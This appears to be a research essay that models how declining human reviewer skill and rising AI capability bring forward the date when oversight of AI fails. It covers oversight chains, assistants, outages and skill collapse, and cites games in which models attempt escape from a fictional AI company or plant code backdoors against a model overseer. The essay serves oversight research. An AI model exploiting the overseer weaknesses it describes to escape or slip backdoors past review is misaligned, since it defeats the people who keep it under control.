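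A slope near zero does not help an overseer who is already likely to lose. In another of Engels and colleagues' games, one model tried to escape from a fictional AI company while another tried to stop it. Stronger models were better at preventing escapes but hardly better at escaping. Even so, oversight had an estimated 9.4% chance of success at a 400-point gap, which is far below any sensible target, so M would already be negative.

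How much human ability moves the date can also depend on how the forecaster defines the error. In a third game, one model hid a backdoor in a program, making it give a wrong result for one chosen input, and another model inspected the code. Measured by wins, the AI's slope was steep and the overseer's was nearly flat, which suggests that AI progress decides the date and human skill hardly matters. The AI's slope was steep because more of the stronger models' backdoors worked. The inspector was no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a strong model than from a weak one.

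If the specified error is a working backdoor, the AI's slope is also close to zero, and the failure date hardly moves with either trend. This may not hold for serious attacks, because these backdoors were simple and often obvious to a human reader. Models played every role, so the slope for human overseers remains unknown.

### The human step in a chain

A person might check a modest AI, which checks a stronger one, which checks the strongest. If each of these three checks has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 73% chance. If the human check's chance drops to 80%, the chain's falls to 65%.

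The person in this chain doesn't have to keep up with the newest AI, because a firm can keep the same modest model as the first link for years. In that case, a is zero for her step, and only her own decline can lower the catch rate. If she declined by 20 points a year, the catch rate would take about seven years to fall from 90% to 80%, a loss of about 140 points.

At the other end of the chain, the strongest AI keeps improving. If each step can bridge 200 points and AI gains 200 a year, the firm will need a fourth step within a year. If that step has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain's chance falls to 66%, nearly the same loss. So even in a chain, fast AI progress probably does more damage than a gradual loss of human skill.

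Small differences add up if the firm has to repeat the process for every new generation of AI and cannot recover from a single failure. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this with a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%:

half-life in rounds = ln(0.5) / ln(P)

P is the chance that the chain succeeds in one round. The chain's half-life is 2.2 rounds when P is 73% and 1.6 rounds when P is 65%. With one new generation a year, the weaker human step would shorten the half-life by about seven months. Even the longer half-life is alarmingly short, so restoring the human step would not make such a chain safe.

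### Three positions on the human side

Forecasters who hold human ability constant are in effect assuming that any change in it is too small to matter, though they rarely argue for this explicitly. The closest thing to an argument is a sensitivity test in the analysis behind *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The analysis estimates that METR's testers would succeed at 22% of the longest tasks. Assuming that better-motivated people would manage 50% or 80% moves the date at which AI matches them from about mid-2026 into 2027. Extrapolating the AI trend differently moves it to about 2029. The analysis concludes that METR needs better human baselines, but the test suggests that the AI trend is the larger source of uncertainty.

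Mitchell and colleagues treat the loss of skill as decisive. They argue that people have to supervise an AI agent while it works, because testing before release can't cover everything it might do, and that using AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it. They reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the next model arrives. The World Economic Forum article adds that only someone who still knows the work can catch the last errors.

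The simple formula doesn't support this position when AI improves quickly, because a large a outweighs a small h. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that the formula leaves out. Companies train AI partly on human approval. If tired reviewers approve any plan that sounds confident, training could reward confident plans that are easy to skim, so worse oversight would make the AI harder to oversee. The human decline would then raise m_H × a as well. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its strength.

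The most optimistic position is that training or enhancement can make people better overseers soon enough. Gan and Gan treat verification capacity as something an organisation can maintain with planned training, and Park and colleagues predict that compulsory practice preserves skill, though less than their headline figure suggests. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI, planted errors and rotation between tasks. Enhancement that starts before birth is much slower, because a child conceived today through embryo selection would turn 25 in about 2052. Drugs or brain implants could work sooner, but researchers would first have to show that they produce a lasting improvement in finding errors, not just in general alertness.

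### If training takes time

Suppose training adds r points a year to reviewers' skill, but only after a delay of L years. If oversight has not failed by then, the failure date is

T = L + (M − aL) / (a − r)

In the slow case, where AI gains 40 points a year, training that adds 20 points a year from the start delays failure from five years to ten. If the training takes two years to have an effect, failure comes after eight years. If it takes four, failure comes after six years, and most of the benefit is lost. In the fast case, any programme that takes a year to work comes too late.

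A quick one-off improvement would do better. Raising reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 90% adds about 140 points, which delays oversight failure by eight and a half months in the fast case and three and a half years in the slow one. A firm might get part of that gain by choosing its reviewers better. Among the ten people in Recchia and colleagues' study who researched questions without AI, the best two scored about 89% and the average was 73%. That difference is equivalent to about 190 points, although in such a small group some of it was surely luck.

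Learning on the job is less promising. In Singh and colleagues' model, the gap between a worker's skill and the AI's can shrink in one period by at most a share proportional to π(1 − π), where π is how often the AI fails. If the failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, that maximum share falls by a factor of about nine. Planted errors could make up for the shortage of real ones. The model also assumes that workers who start below the AI's level stay below it after a period of full involvement.

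Training therefore helps most if it begins well before oversight is close to failing. Schooling is too slow to help by the dates most AI forecasters now discuss, because today's 15-year-olds won't be experienced reviewers until around 2040. Short courses for current reviewers could still help, particularly if they bring a lasting jump in skill rather than a slow yearly gain.

### If overseers have AI assistants

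An overseer's assistant usually improves along with the AI she oversees. Suppose each point the AI gains also makes her assistant good enough to give her back a share s of that point. Suppose too that only a share w of any change in her own ability affects how well the two perform together. The failure date is then

T = M / ((1 − s) × a − w × h)

If the AI gains 200 points a year and s is 80%, the net loss is 40 points a year. With w at 1, assistance turns the fast case into the slow one, and oversight fails after 3.3, 5 or 10 years, depending on the human trend. Good assistants would then make human skill more important, because they would remove most of the AI's lead and the human trend would account for a large part of the rest.

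With w at 10%, however, failure comes after 4.8, 5 or 5.3 years depending on the human trend, so the trend again makes little difference. In Gan and Gan's model, skill usually adds less to detection as the checker improves, which suggests that w will often be small. For example, w is about zero for a reviewer who agrees with every warning from her scanner and never looks for anything else.

The positions seem to depend mainly on this point. If assistants can do everything the overseer does, forecasters can safely ignore her skill as long as the assistants are trustworthy and keep working. If she notices things they miss, such as a correct program that does something the customer never wanted, then w is higher and losing her skill could bring oversight failure forward by years. Mitchell and colleagues add that someone must still be able to judge an assistant's explanations, and that these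 explanations can lead the overseer to accept a wrong answer. To measure w, researchers would have to give reviewers of different ability the same assistant and compare how many planted errors each reviewer-assistant pair finds.

### If the assistant stops working

When an assistant fails, the overseer has only her own ability left, so s drops to zero and w rises to one. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the fall from 99.3% to 21.5% with the strongest checker equals almost 1,100 Elo points, or more than five years of AI progress in the fast case. With the weakest checker, the fall equals only about 136 points, or eight months.

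A forecast therefore needs one failure date for normal work and another for outages. The second could already have passed in an organisation whose ordinary results look excellent. This is a serious objection to the view that human change is too small to matter, because a slow decline in unaided ability can go unnoticed for years and then determine whether oversight fails during a single outage.

Guarding against outages may cost less than this suggests. In the same illustration, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any outage adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing for the other two organisations. Without that reserve, the organisation with the strongest checker can still raise its catch rate during an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% by letting reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%.

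Detecting 99% of attacks without the checker would be far harder. The organisation with the middle checker would need 6.3 times its present trained skill, or about four times if it accepted the higher false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan point out that some plans for controlling untrusted AI assume that a human audit always reveals a successful attack. If auditors lose skill, such a plan becomes less safe even when the number of audits stays the same. Pausing the AI is then probably a better safeguard than relying on people to take over.

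### If skill collapses suddenly

Some models of skill loss contain a threshold beyond which ability collapses. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), skill z, on a scale from 0 to 1, can settle above zero only where

z^(γ − 1) × (1 − z) = ρ(1 − s) / (ηs)

In this equation, s is how much people still explore problems for themselves, η is how fast they learn, ρ is how fast they forget, and γ is how much existing skill helps them learn. When γ is 2, the left side cannot exceed 0.25. If people explore too little, the equation therefore has no solution and skill falls towards zero.

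Suppose people forget a tenth as fast as they learn (ρ = 0.1, η = 1). Skill can then settle at 0.89 if s is 0.5 and at 0.63 if s is 0.30, but it cannot settle above zero if s is 0.28. Greater reliance on AI lowers s, so even a small increase can cause a large loss of skill when people are already near the threshold. In the same model, AI speeds up learning if it makes people explore more.

But a collapse in this model can be slow. With s at 0.28, skill takes about 190 time units to fall from 0.63 to 0.30, whereas someone who stopped exploring altogether would lose half her skill in seven units. If one unit is a month, people just past the threshold might have years to notice that they were getting worse.

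For the failure date, what matters is whether the loss comes before AI has already used up the margin. If people are otherwise unchanged, a sudden loss of S points after C years makes oversight fail at once if

S ≥ M − a × C

Suppose reviewers lose 114 points after two and a half years, the larger estimate of the Polish doctors' loss. In the slow case, their margin has by then shrunk to 100 points, so oversight fails immediately instead of after five years. In the fast case, oversight has already failed a year and a half before the loss, so the loss doesn't change the date. A collapse in human ability is therefore most dangerous when AI improves slowly, or when a stronger AI is hardly any better at evading its overseers.

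A collapse may also be reversible. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, people can always recover by working without AI, but the paper acknowledges that relearning may become harder after long disuse in some fields. If experienced reviewers can regain their skill within weeks, a firm could pause its AI and retrain them. If retraining takes years and AI keeps improving elsewhere in the meantime, the reviewers may still be unable to check its work when they return.
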